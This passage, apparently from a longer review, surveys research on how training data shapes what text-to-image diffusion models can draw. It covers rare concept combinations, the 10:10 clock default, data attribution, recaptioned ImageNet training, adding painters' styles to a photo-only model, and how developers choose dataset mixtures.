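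Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran another controlled test, with handwritten digits, in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*. Ten digits, four digit colours and four background colours give 160 combinations. They trained a model on 120 of these, leaving out four pairings of digit colour and background, such as pink on dark purple, for all ten digits. They then gave the trained model one picture of a missing combination. Their method searched for typical images near that picture in the model's distribution, merged three of them and used the result to guide generation.

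The pictures scored 63% on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 6.5% for using the closest trained category. For faces with missing combinations of attributes, such as smiling or blond hair, the scores were only 15.6% and 1.5%.

Wang and colleagues also tried two backgrounds that were missing from the training set, which had only deep red, navy, dark purple and dark brown backgrounds. The method recovered a pink digit on black, but for a pink digit on white, it found images with the usual dark backgrounds and produced speckled noise. They describe black as within the range of the trained colours and white as far outside it. Black is actually just outside that range, because no mixture of the four colours can be darker than the darkest of them. The result still suggests that a model can go slightly beyond its training data but fails further out. This part of the study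 shows only one example for each background, and the search method could be partly responsible for the failure on white.

### Pianos and submarines

Images of coloured digits contain few concepts, all about equally common. *Imbalance in Balance*, the 2025 paper that proposed a training loss for rare concepts, ran similar tests with ordinary photographs and captions. The researchers chose two pairs of concepts that never appeared together in a set of 31 million captioned images. They trained a model further on images of each concept separately, then asked it for both at once. They used a second model, which answers questions about images, to check whether both things were present and related as the caption required.

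| Pair | Images of the common concept | Images of the rare concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Using five times as many images in the same proportions made no clear difference. Balancing the data by removing most images of the common concept roughly tripled the success rate. Each pair had only 25 test captions, so success rates of 16% and 20% may differ by a single picture, but the gain from balancing is too large to explain that way.

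Balance may not be the whole cause, because the balanced model also trained on the rare concept about fifty times as often. All the models trained for 20,000 steps, but the rare concept made up half of the images in the balanced set and only about 1% in the unbalanced piano and submarine sets. Training the unbalanced model for longer, or showing it the same rare images more often, would help separate the effect of balance from the effect of repetition. Under either explanation, the number of images alone doesn't reliably predict whether a concept will combine with others.

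Larger models didn't solve the problem either. On a separate test of difficult combinations, increasing model size from 100 million to 200 million parameters helped, but increasing it further to 1 billion helped much less.

### When the usual pairing wins

Many failed prompts combine two things that a model can draw separately. In *RADIANCE*, Ni, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of "a thorny dolphin", for which models draw either an ordinary dolphin or a spiky creature that no longer looks like a dolphin. For "a butterfly shaped bowl", models may draw a normal bowl with a butterfly next to it. Ni and colleagues call the cause prior dominance, meaning that the denoising steps drift towards the usual dolphin because dolphins are common in the training data and thorny ones are almost absent.

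A missing pairing alone can't explain a failure, because small models can handle missing pairings. In *Concept-TRAK*, Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, and had it generate red triangles. The thorny dolphin is a similar case, since practically every dolphin in training is smooth, just as every triangle was blue. But the small model received colour and shape as separate labels, and red looks the same on any shape. Thorns have to follow the curve of a dolphin's back, and a caption doesn't mark which of its words are independent of each other.

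Even common things can crowd each other out. Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Steer Away from Mode Collisions*, consider why "a cat and a dog" sometimes produces only one animal. They suggest that some training pictures show a large cat with a barely visible dog in the background, so a model may give such pictures a high probability for the joint prompt. Their remedy is to sample from

$$\tilde{p}(x \mid \text{cat and dog}) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{cat and dog})}{p(x \mid \text{cat})\; p(x \mid \text{dog})}$$

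which lowers the probability of pictures that would suit "a cat" or "a dog" alone. With Stable Diffusion XL, this led to fewer missing or distorted concepts. The improvement is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't tell us what the training pictures contain.

The same reasoning applies to clocks. Advertisers usually set watches to ten past ten. Suppose that 70% of clock photographs show 10:10 and 0.5% show 2:35 (both figures are invented). By Bayes' rule,

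$$p(\text{hands} \mid \text{words}) \propto p(\text{hands})\, p(\text{words} \mid \text{hands})$$

so the words "a clock showing 2:35" must be more than 140 times as probable for a clock at 2:35 as for one at 10:10 before the requested time wins. A perfect model would clear that bar easily, because few people would write "2:35" under a clock at 10:10. A real model has to learn the link from captions, and if they rarely mention the time, it has little to learn from.

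### Ten past ten in 2026

*It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 image models in October 2026 with prompts that described three identical clocks in a row. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. The 20 models current at the time also received prompts for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. They got all three clocks right in 34% of pictures when the prompt gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described the position of each hand in words. Adding a simple drawing of the three dials raised the success rate to 75%.

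The averages hide large differences between models, as these ten show.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 with no time requested (of 27) | Pictures fully correct with digits (of 9) | Pictures fully correct with a drawing (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Grok Imagine 2.0 | 21 | 8 | 8 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro | 27 | 5 | 9 |
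| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.3 Image | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 | 0 | 1 |

Some leading models have therefore solved this version of the problem, while others still don't follow the request. A strong default doesn't prevent a model from drawing other times. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew 10:10 when the prompt didn't specify a time, yet it drew every requested time correctly. Ideogram 4.5 rarely defaulted to 10:10 and still got no picture fully right from a text prompt. Its main difficulty must be turning a time into the positions of two clock hands, rather than overcoming the usual pose.

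The results with the drawing support the same conclusion. MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct pictures to nine out of nine, so it could draw the hands in those positions but hadn't done so from the words alone. In an earlier round, some models printed the requested time on the dial or in a date window and left the hands at 10:10. The drawing may also have helped by making some dials plainer and so easier to draw or read.

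Cazzaniga used AI models to read the clocks, with a person deciding the few cases they couldn't settle, and allowed the minute hand to be off by five minutes. Nine pictures per model are too few to rank the models precisely, but a repeat on a second platform gave similar results for the 12 models available on both. Cazzaniga didn't examine training data, so the link to advertisements remains a plausible guess.

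Adding more pictures of other times may not be enough to fix this. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5 and Flux.1. Both hands were within 6° of the correct position for the requested time in fewer than 1% of pictures. They then built a set of 10,406 clock pictures that covers almost every minute of a 12-hour dial and doesn't favour 10:10. After they trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on these pictures, with the time given as text, it still met that standard less than 1% of the time.

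Results improved when the researchers stated the time differently. They converted the angle of each hand into its sine and cosine and fed these numbers into the prompt in place of words. During training, they also tied each hand's numbers to the part of the picture where that hand was. The success rate rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which program read the clocks, and people who read a sample found 75% correct. A model can thus learn very little or a great deal from the same kind of picture, depending on how the picture is described during training.

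Image generators are also known for failing to draw a wine glass filled to the brim, since people usually photograph wine in partly filled glasses. Cazzaniga mentions this example but measured only clocks, so we can't tell from those results which current models would fill the glass. The closest measured case is drawing a requested fraction of a pizza or pie. Güzelant and colleagues found that the four older models came within 0.10 of the requested fraction about 20% of the time. Drawing half a pizza every time would score about the same, and the amounts the models drew had almost no correlation with the amounts requested. Training with angles raised the success rate to 89.5%.

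### Tracing a picture back to its training images

The most direct way to find out what a training image contributed would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of images, so data attribution methods estimate the effect. A common estimate is the influence function

$$I(i, c) = g_c^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the direction in which training image $i$ pushes the model's parameters, and $g_c$ is the direction that changes whatever the researchers want to explain. The matrix $H$ accounts for how sensitive the training loss is to each change. If the two directions agree, the image gets a high score. For a large model these directions have hundreds of millions of entries or more, so an earlier method called TRAK compresses them with random projections.

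Older methods trace a whole picture to training images at once. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, they tend to return other pencil drawings. Park and colleagues trace one concept at a time. To isolate Pikachu, they compare the model's predictions for the full prompt with its predictions for "pencil drawing", and use the difference for the trace. They ran a separate trace for each concept in a Stable Diffusion 1.4 picture of "a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square", and the traces returned teddy bears, skateboards and views of Times Square.

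The model trained without red triangles gives a clearer test, because no training image had both the shape and the colour of the generated picture. When Park and colleagues traced the shape of a generated red triangle, 80% of the ten highest-scoring training images were triangles, and when they traced its colour, 90% were red. Two of the older methods returned only blue triangles, so they scored 100% for shape and 0% for colour.

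These scores show that the method finds images of the right concept, but not that it finds the images the model learned the concept from. An ordinary image search for "triangle" would also score 100%. A test with known causes is harder to arrange. Park and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion a new word from a few example pictures, left the rest of the model unchanged, and hid the examples among 100,000 images from LAION. In a sample of 48 cases, their method placed 95.5% of the examples in its top ten, compared with 4% for TRAK. There is good evidence that the examples taught the model the word, but the word was added after the model's original training, and a concept learned among billions of images could behave differently.

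The search for the teddy bear also covered only 100,000 LAION images, fewer than one in 20,000 of the collection's English pairs. It returned the highest-scoring images in that sample, but the most influential images in the full training set are probably outside it. Finding separate groups of images does not prove that the model invented the combination, because the method looks for each concept on its own. It would return three groups even if the data included a photograph of a teddy bear on a skateboard.

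For common concepts, there may be no short list of responsible images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 portraits, with no images in common, and the networks still generated nearly the same face. If replacing every photograph changes so little, removing any one of them should change almost nothing. A trace for "teddy bear" is then best read as showing the kind of picture the model learned from. Individual images matter more when a concept has only a few of them, or when the model has memorised one.

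## 2024 to 2026: Training models on deliberately restricted data

Researchers can study the effect of training data by choosing the images, training a model on them and seeing what it can draw. This costs more than starting from a finished model and working back to its data, as most studies of frequency and recombination do, but it gives clearer answers. In *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trained text-to-image models on ImageNet alone. Ren and colleagues trained one on photographs after filtering out the art, then tried to teach it painters' styles. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each of 12 public datasets and also tested mixtures of them.

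### How GenEval marks a picture

The ImageNet experiment relies on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains what its prompt describes. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) built its 553 prompts from templates, using the names of 80 everyday objects from COCO. The prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, two to four of the same object, an object in a given colour, two objects in given positions, and two objects in different colours.

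A program marks the pictures. An object detector trained on COCO finds the objects and draws a box around each. The program counts the boxes and compares their centres to check positions. For colours, it cuts out the object, puts it on a grey background and has CLIP pick the colour that fits best. A picture passes only if everything in the prompt is right. If $a_k$ is the share of pictures that pass in task $k$, the overall score is

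$$\text{GenEval} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} a_k$$

A model that always passed the one-object task and failed the other five would score 0.17. In 2023, the program agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, and the annotators agreed with each other on 88%. The best model that Ghosh and colleagues tested scored 0.61 overall, and none of the models placed two objects correctly in more than 15% of its pictures.

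### The same photographs with longer captions

ImageNet's photographs have category labels but no captions, so Degeorge and colleagues first captioned each one "an image of [category]" and trained two diffusion models, DiT-I and TextRIN-I. They then had the captioning model LLaVA write a paragraph about each photograph and trained both models again on the same 1.28 million images.

| Model | Captions | GenEval | FID on ImageNet (lower is better) |
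|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-I | Category name | 0.11 | 20.14 |
| DiT-I | Paragraph | 0.55 | 6.29 |
| TextRIN-I | Category name | 0.17 | 84.77 |
| TextRIN-I | Paragraph | 0.55 | 6.16 |

Recaptioning replaces labels or web text with descriptions from another model. Zeng and colleagues trace its success to Google's Parti (2022) and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 (2023). Both showed that training on detailed machine-written captions can substantially improve how well a model follows prompts, and most text-to-image models since have used such captions.

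Degeorge and colleagues give three reasons for the improvement. The first is that the short captions contain about a thousand category names but almost no words for colours, numbers or positions, so a model has little from which to learn what "to the left of" means.

The second is that a short caption ties everything in the photograph to a single name. If no caption ever mentions the lawn under a golden retriever, the model may learn grass as part of what "golden retriever" means, much as the classifier behind the dumbbell pictures had apparently learned arms as part of dumbbells. When captions mention both the dog and the grass, the model can learn them separately, because other photographs show grass with different animals and retrievers on sofas.

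The third is that long captions name things that have no ImageNet category, such as people, roads and water. Many ImageNet photographs show faces, but hardly any of its categories are for people. The long captions turned these photographs into examples of people without adding images. This is a good reason to count a concept only where the image shows it and the caption names it, as Udandarao and colleagues did.

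Some of the gap may come from the test itself. Degeorge and colleagues used a language model to expand GenEval's short prompts before generating pictures. If the models trained on category names also received expanded prompts, they had to interpret sentences unlike any in their training. After TextRIN-I was trained on long captions, expanding the prompts raised its score only from 0.51 to 0.55.

"ImageNet alone" also describes only the photographs used to train the generator. LLaVA, which wrote the captions, was trained on other images, the prompt encoder was trained on other text, and most of the models used Stable Diffusion's image-compression network. The compression network wasn't essential, since JiT-I, which works directly on pixels, reached 0.54 without it. The captioner's outside training is harder to discount, because LLaVA supplied the names for everything outside ImageNet's categories.

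One sample published by Degeorge and colleagues combines a tortoise's body with a giraffe's head and neck. ImageNet's 1,000 categories don't include giraffes, and the ImageNet generator that Nguyen and colleagues steered with captions failed to draw one. Degeorge and colleagues suggest that their model approximates unfamiliar things from related patterns, with help from the text encoder. The training photographs may also include a few giraffes that LLaVA named in its captions, and searching the captions for "giraffe" could help establish whether they do.

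### Pasting one photograph into another

Two problems remained with longer captions. After about 200,000 training steps, GenEval scores began to fall for models that work on compressed images. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits its training images so closely that it handles new requests less well. The models also had trouble depicting several objects at once, probably because most ImageNet photographs centre on one.

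Degeorge and colleagues addressed both with CutMix, which places a photograph from one category inside a photograph from another. The added photograph takes up between a sixteenth and a half of the composite. LLaVA then captioned the composite, following instructions to treat it as a single scene. One of these captions describes a husky lying in the snow beside a glass of red wine.

A model trained on such composites might learn to draw the visible edges between the two photographs. To prevent this, the researchers used composites only at high noise levels, where the noise hides the edges. A diffusion model determines the rough layout of a picture at those levels, so it can learn where things can go from the composites and fine detail from ordinary photographs.

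| Model | Long captions only | With random cropping | With CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-I | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| TextRIN-I | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| SiT-I (flow matching) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| JiT-I (works on pixels) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

SiT-I gained ten points from CutMix, and its success rate for two objects in different colours rose from 24% to 40%. New combinations can't be the only cause, because random cropping, which adds none, raised SiT-I's score by eight points. Most of the gain may therefore come from less overfitting. For DiT-I and TextRIN-I, CutMix helped slightly while cropping didn't, which suggests that the new combinations also helped somewhat.

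CutMix also sometimes caused the models to draw two separate pictures with a jagged seam between them when a prompt combined things that rarely belong together. Training at a higher resolution made this much less common.

Larger models didn't follow prompts any better. Three sizes of SiT-I with CutMix scored 0.61, 0.58 and 0.61, from smallest to largest, although the largest did slightly better on automatic measures of attractiveness. Degeorge and colleagues think the smallest model had already learned most of what ImageNet can teach about combining objects. Brock and colleagues had also found that widening BigGAN didn't help on ImageNet.

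### What a score of 0.67 shows

The final model has a billion parameters and combines long captions, CutMix and a higher resolution with a method called MIRO. During training, MIRO also gives the model scores from programs that predict human preferences. The model scored 0.67 on GenEval, the same as FLUX-dev, a much larger model from Black Forest Labs.

| GenEval task | ImageNet model (1 billion parameters) | FLUX-dev (12 billion) |
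|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Counting | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Colour | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Position | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Two objects, two colours | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Overall | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The totals are equal despite a large difference in counting. ImageNet may have too few photographs of exactly three or four of the same object, or LLaVA may have miscounted the objects. Checking a sample of the captions that contain numbers would help distinguish between these explanations.

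The match with FLUX-dev also seems to depend on the ImageNet model having received expanded prompts. FLUX-dev scored 0.67 in the comparison. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured 0.63 for FLUX-dev with the original short prompts and 0.80 with expanded ones, so the 0.67 probably came from short prompts. If both models received expanded prompts, FLUX-dev would probably lead by more than ten points.

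GenEval also tests very little of what people ask image generators to draw. Its 80 objects include no named people, buildings or artists, and none of its prompts requires a paragraph of legible text. On DPG-Bench, which has longer and more detailed prompts, the ImageNet model scored 81.2 and FLUX-dev 84.0. FLUX-dev also did better on all four automatic measures of human preference. The experiment shows that 1.28 million well-described photographs are enough for a model to learn to combine common objects and colours, but it can't show that the other images in larger datasets are unnecessary, because GenEval rarely tests what they contain.

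GenEval no longer separates the best models. Recent models score about 0.90, according to *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026). *RAISE* (2026), a method that checks and refines pictures over several rounds, reached 0.94. Many of the remaining failures are scoring errors. Kamath and colleagues had people judge the output of eight models. The judges accepted 96.7% of the pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while GenEval's program accepted 82.1%. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. *SANEval* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between GenEval's scores and human ratings.

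Image generators still make mistakes on harder tests. Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 from prompts with three to ten elements, such as objects, colours and numbers. The best models got 85.3% of the individual elements right, but the top score for complete prompts was only 35.8%. Small errors add up over a whole prompt, so if each element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of the pictures would be completely correct.

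*GenOlympiad* sets 801 tasks chosen for their difficulty, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, got 23.9% entirely right. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws by writing code for a web page, got 40.5%, although its pictures were less attractive. GPT-Image-2.5 improved from 14.9% to 33.0% when another language model rewrote the prompts, so part of its trouble is working out what to draw.

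### Teaching a painter's style to a model trained on photographs

Degeorge and colleagues kept the photographs and changed the captions, while Ren and colleagues removed art from the training data. Ren's team started with SA-1B, a set of about 11 million photographs with captions from LLaVA, and dropped every image whose caption contained a word such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism". They then used CLIP to score the remaining images for similarity to about 30 art terms and removed those with high scores, which left 9.11 million images.

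One of the researchers checked 10,000 images from before the filter and 10,000 from after it, and found artwork in 315 of the first group and 71 of the second. Those 71 included 38 with sculptures, 12 with logos, 12 with installation art and 3 with drawings, but none with paintings. At that rate, about 65,000 images with artwork would remain in the full set. Finding no paintings in the sample is also consistent with up to about 2,700 paintings in the full set, though these would probably be spread over many artists.

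Stability AI's account of Greg Rutkowski's disappearing style suggests that a generator can also pick up styles from its text network, so filtering the photographs alone wouldn't have been enough. Ren and colleagues therefore replaced Stable Diffusion's text network, CLIP, with BERT, a language model that may associate Van Gogh with sunflowers but was trained only on text. They also trained their own image-compression network.

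They then chose 17 artists from WikiArt and collected between 9 and 50 paintings by each, with an average of 22. For each artist, they trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for 1,000 steps and left the original model unchanged. Each painting's caption described its content and ended with "in the style of sks art", where "sks" is a meaningless word. The training loss has two parts:

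$$L = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}(x_t, C^*) - \epsilon \rVert^2 + w\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}(x_t, C) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, C) \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the adapter and $x_t$ for a painting with noise $\epsilon$ added. The caption $C^*$ includes the style phrase and $C$ leaves it out. The first part trains the model to remove noise from the painting when the caption includes the phrase. The second, with $w = 50$, keeps the model's prediction close to the original model's when the caption omits it, which pushes the model to link the brushwork to the phrase rather than to boats or trees. In a test of restyling existing pictures, an automatic score for style similarity was 0.29 with the second part and 0.14 without it.

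In the user study, Ren and colleagues showed people three works by an artist and two generated pictures, and asked which generated picture better matched the artist's style. They kept 2,242 answers from 42 people who passed a reliability check. People preferred the adapted model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 76.2% of cases when Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name, but in 31.5% when Stable Diffusion used StyleAligned, a method that transfers a style without further training.

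The 76.2% figure makes the adapted model look better than it is, because that model had trained on chosen paintings while Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name. In a fairer comparison, Ren and colleagues used the same adapter on both models and found them about equal at restyling pictures. Prior exposure to art still helps with some methods, such as StyleAligned, whose style score was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion but 0.22 on the model trained on photographs.

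Ren and colleagues tested whether their model had already learned these styles from images that slipped through the filter. They kept its weights fixed and searched for an input that could stand in for a word and make the model produce images in Van Gogh's style. The search worked on Stable Diffusion but failed on their model. The test covered one painter and a few sample images, but it suggests that the adapter added the style rather than uncovering it.

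Ren and colleagues also trained an adapter on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission. Kenny found the compositions weak but recognised his gradations of shape and landscape, and thought people who know his work would recognise them too. He called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

Withholding work from training gives artists only limited protection. If a developer leaves out all of a painter's pictures, the finished model probably won't respond to the painter's name, but anyone who collects a couple of dozen pictures can add the style afterwards. That number is far below most of the imitation thresholds for artists, which apply to training from scratch. Withholding work does mean that imitation takes deliberate effort by someone with access to the pictures. To prevent imitation completely, an artist would have to control every copy online. Ren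 and colleagues warn that limits on training data may not be enough to protect a style.

### One model for each dataset

The 12 datasets that Zeng and colleagues used contain 168 million images. Seven consist of real images, including YFCC, Places, iNaturalist (wildlife photographs) and ImageNet-22K, which is nearly all of ImageNet. Three contain AI-generated images, and two contain images of text. The same model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the captions for almost all of them, so differences between the results come mainly from the images.

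Zeng and colleagues trained one model on each dataset and tested it on three benchmarks. DPG-Bench measures how well images follow detailed prompts, PRISM-Bench also rates their appearance, and LongText-Bench checks whether long passages of text are rendered correctly. Among the real-image datasets, ImageNet-22K and YFCC gave the best overall results, while iNaturalist gave by far the worst, probably because it covers a narrow subject. The ranking stayed largely the same when every dataset was cut to a million images, so size alone doesn't explain it.

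A model trained only on ImageNet-22K scored 83.7 on DPG-Bench, one point below the 84.7 for all 12 datasets combined, but only 0.007 on LongText-Bench. TextAtlas, a collection of images containing a lot of text, was the only dataset that led to a good LongText-Bench score. Training on RenderedText, which has 12 million images of handwriting on virtual sheets of paper, led to a poor one. Images of letters are therefore not enough to teach a model to reproduce a sign or a page, perhaps because the letters also need to appear in varied layouts and settings.

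Next, Zeng and colleagues removed one kind of image at a time from the combined set. Removing the real images lowered the DPG score, and removing the AI-generated ones lowered the PRISM score. The LongText score rose and fell with the share of text images, which was 10.4% in the full set, 66.7% without the real images and zero without the two text sets.

The PRISM result may be partly because half of PRISM's prompts came from FLUX-Reason, one of the AI-generated datasets. FLUX-Reason's makers removed the selected examples before releasing it, and Zeng and colleagues found no exact copies of the prompts in the training captions. But training on FLUX-Reason still exposes a model to very similar prompts, so the model's good score is weaker evidence for the value of AI-generated pictures in general.

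### Equal shares, with and without Places

YFCC supplies 98 million of the 168 million images, so it makes up more than half of the training data when the datasets are simply combined. Zeng and colleagues tried limiting the influence of large datasets and found that giving all 12 equal shares worked well. Compared with simple combination, equal shares raised the DPG score from 84.7 to 85.1, PRISM from 56.4 to 58.2 and LongText from 0.21 to 0.34. Giving any one dataset three or five times the weight of the others did not improve results overall.

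They then dropped the weakest real-image datasets one by one. The number of datasets left determines the share of text images in the table.

| Datasets with equal shares | Text images | DPG | PRISM | LongText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 16.7% | 85.14 | 58.2 | 0.335 |
| Without iNaturalist | 18.2% | 85.56 | 58.7 | 0.384 |
| Also without Megalith (photographs) | 20.0% | 85.13 | 59.0 | 0.438 |
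| Also without Places | 22.2% | 85.18 | 57.9 | 0.453 |

Removing the 8 million pictures of scenes in Places hardly changed the DPG score and lowered PRISM by about a point. A generator evidently doesn't need Places to draw a kitchen or a street that a detailed prompt describes, although a network trained on Places had filled DeepDream's pictures with buildings. The seven remaining datasets that aren't made up of text images contain plenty of rooms and streets, and Qwen3-VL names them in the captions. This test wouldn't reveal the loss of an unusual kind of scene that only Places covers well unless the benchmark prompts included it.

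The LongText score rose at every step, probably because each removal gave the text images a larger share. The same effect may explain part of the gain from giving each dataset an equal share, which increased the proportion of text images from 10.4% to 16.7%. The result of that rule also depends on how the images are divided into datasets. If YFCC came as two datasets of 49 million images each, its photographs would get twice the weight.

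### Long captions and short prompts

A model trained only on long captions can fail on short prompts. Zeng and colleagues trained six models on ImageNet-22K with different proportions of one-sentence and one-paragraph captions, and tested each on GenEval with three versions of the prompts.

| Long captions in training | Original short prompts | Same prompts repeated 12 times | Prompts rewritten as paragraphs |
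|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The bottom row shows that the model could draw the objects all along. Repeating a prompt 12 times adds no information, but it raised the score from 0.17 to 0.49, apparently only because the text became about as long as the training captions. Rewriting the prompt as a natural paragraph raised the score further. TextRIN-I, which was also trained on long captions, lost only four points on short prompts, so the size of the effect must also depend on other features of the model.

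Long captions combined with prompt rewriting gave the best scores, and Zeng and colleagues used this combination in their final model. This choice makes rewriting nearly essential, because users often type short prompts. The language model that rewrites these prompts fills in much of what the user left open, which carries the risk of stereotypes that Urman and colleagues found.

The choice of captioner also mattered. Zeng and colleagues compared generators trained on the same ImageNet-22K images with captions from five different models, and found large differences. The better captions tended to be longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of accuracy and length.

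### Far fewer images

Zeng and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of ImageNet-22K, using the same number of training steps each time. Cutting the dataset from 13.7 million images to 0.4 million reduced performance only slightly, particularly when each image had five different captions. Performance dropped substantially only at 0.1 million images. Each image appeared about 19 times during training on the full dataset and about 640 times during training on the 0.4 million subset.

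The mixture of 11 datasets with equal shares was similarly robust.

| Images kept from each dataset | Different images used | DPG | PRISM | LongText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.1 million | 85.56 | 58.7 | 0.384 |
| 1 million | 11.0 million | 85.34 | 57.7 | 0.384 |
| 0.4 million | 4.4 million | 84.67 | 57.7 | 0.382 |
| 0.1 million | 1.1 million | 84.71 | 57.4 | 0.349 |

This seems to conflict with the finding by Udandarao and colleagues that performance on a concept rises with the logarithm of its frequency. Reducing ImageNet-22K to 0.4 million images leaves a thirty-fourth of the pictures of each concept, which should lower every score noticeably. One likely explanation is that the benchmarks mostly test common things, which still have thousands of pictures after the cut. The average across ImageNet-22K's nearly 22,000 categories is only 18 pictures, so a test with rare birds and musical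 instruments might show a much larger loss. None of the three benchmarks checks for copied training images, and showing a model each picture 640 times could make copying more common.

Degeorge and colleagues had seen overfitting with 1.28 million photographs, but Zeng and colleagues used a third as many with little loss. The extra captions may explain part of the difference, since five descriptions of a photograph make it harder for a model to connect the image with one particular text. The broader range of categories in ImageNet-22K may also have helped, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

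Zeng and colleagues used what they had learned to train i1, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 of the datasets. It scored 0.84 on GenEval and 0.92 on LongText-Bench, ahead of FLUX-dev on both (0.66 and 0.61). Its pictures still look clearly worse than those of the leading models with published weights. It often distorts faces and hands in pictures of groups, a problem BigGAN also had.

### Images, captions and variety

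Removing images at random from a large dataset leaves most kinds of image in it. This helps explain why removing 97% of ImageNet-22K did little harm, while leaving out the two text datasets, which made up only a tenth of the combined set, badly damaged one ability. Once a model has a few hundred thousand varied images, the total number is a poor predictor of what it will be able to draw.

Captions determine how much of that variety a prompt can produce. ImageNet contained people and roads, but they were of little use to a text-to-image model until LLaVA's captions mentioned them. But recaptioning can't add what the photographs lack. The generator trained on recaptioned ImageNet-22K still couldn't render text in its images, even though the same model had captioned both ImageNet-22K and TextAtlas.

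The experiment with painters shows that some gaps are easy to fill later. About 20 paintings were enough because the model could already draw boats, trees and faces, and only had to learn a new way of rendering them. Long text may be harder to add, since a model has to learn the shape of every letter and how to arrange letters into words. Nobody in these three projects tested whether 20 pages of text would be enough.

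An experiment could separate variety from quantity more cleanly by comparing models trained on two sets of 400,000 photographs from ImageNet-22K, one with about 18 from every category and the other with about 600 from each of 650 categories. If the photographs were captioned and the models trained in the same way, any difference in results would come from how the photographs were spread across categories. The test would need prompts for rare things as well as common ones, because a model trained on the narrower set might draw a dog or a bus just as well but be unable to draw an ocarina.

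## 2025 to 2026: How developers now choose the mixture

Training a large image generator costs too much to repeat with dozens of different datasets, so developers tend to plan the mixture in advance. They list the kinds of image they want, count what they have and collect more where the count is low. This has brought back category lists, which the builders of web-scraped datasets had done without. Developers use the new categories only to set how many images of each kind the model trains on. The text paired with each image comes from a caption rather than a category label, as it did in ImageNet.

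### Four groups of images

In *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba describes how it sorted billions of captioned images into four groups.

| Group | Share | Contents | What it should teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | about 55% | Objects, landscapes, cities, plants, animals, interiors, food | Realistic and varied pictures in general |
| Design | about 27% | Posters, slides, user interfaces, paintings, sculptures, digital art | Styles, layouts and text |
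| People | about 13% | Portraits, sports, other activities | Realistic and varied people |
| Synthetic | about 5% | Text drawn by a program | Legible text, including rare characters |

The name "nature" is misleading, because the group also includes any image that doesn't clearly belong to people or design. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) quotes a finer breakdown of the same data, in which animals, landscapes and plants make up only 12.5% of the set. Objects make up 21.7%, urban scenes 13.6% and food 7.0%. The synthetic group contains no AI-generated images, which the Qwen team avoided because they can pass on visual errors, distorted text and biases. The team wanted a balanced set that resembles the real world, but its chapter on data includes no experiment with other proportions.

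Other developers use similar groups. The text-to-image data for FireRed-Image-Edit, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu, is 57.7% nature, 22.6% design and 19.7% people, according to *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026). This agreement is weak evidence that the shares are right, because developers borrow from one another. FireRed-Image-Edit builds on Qwen-Image, and *Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the categories of an open dataset partly on Qwen-Image's report.

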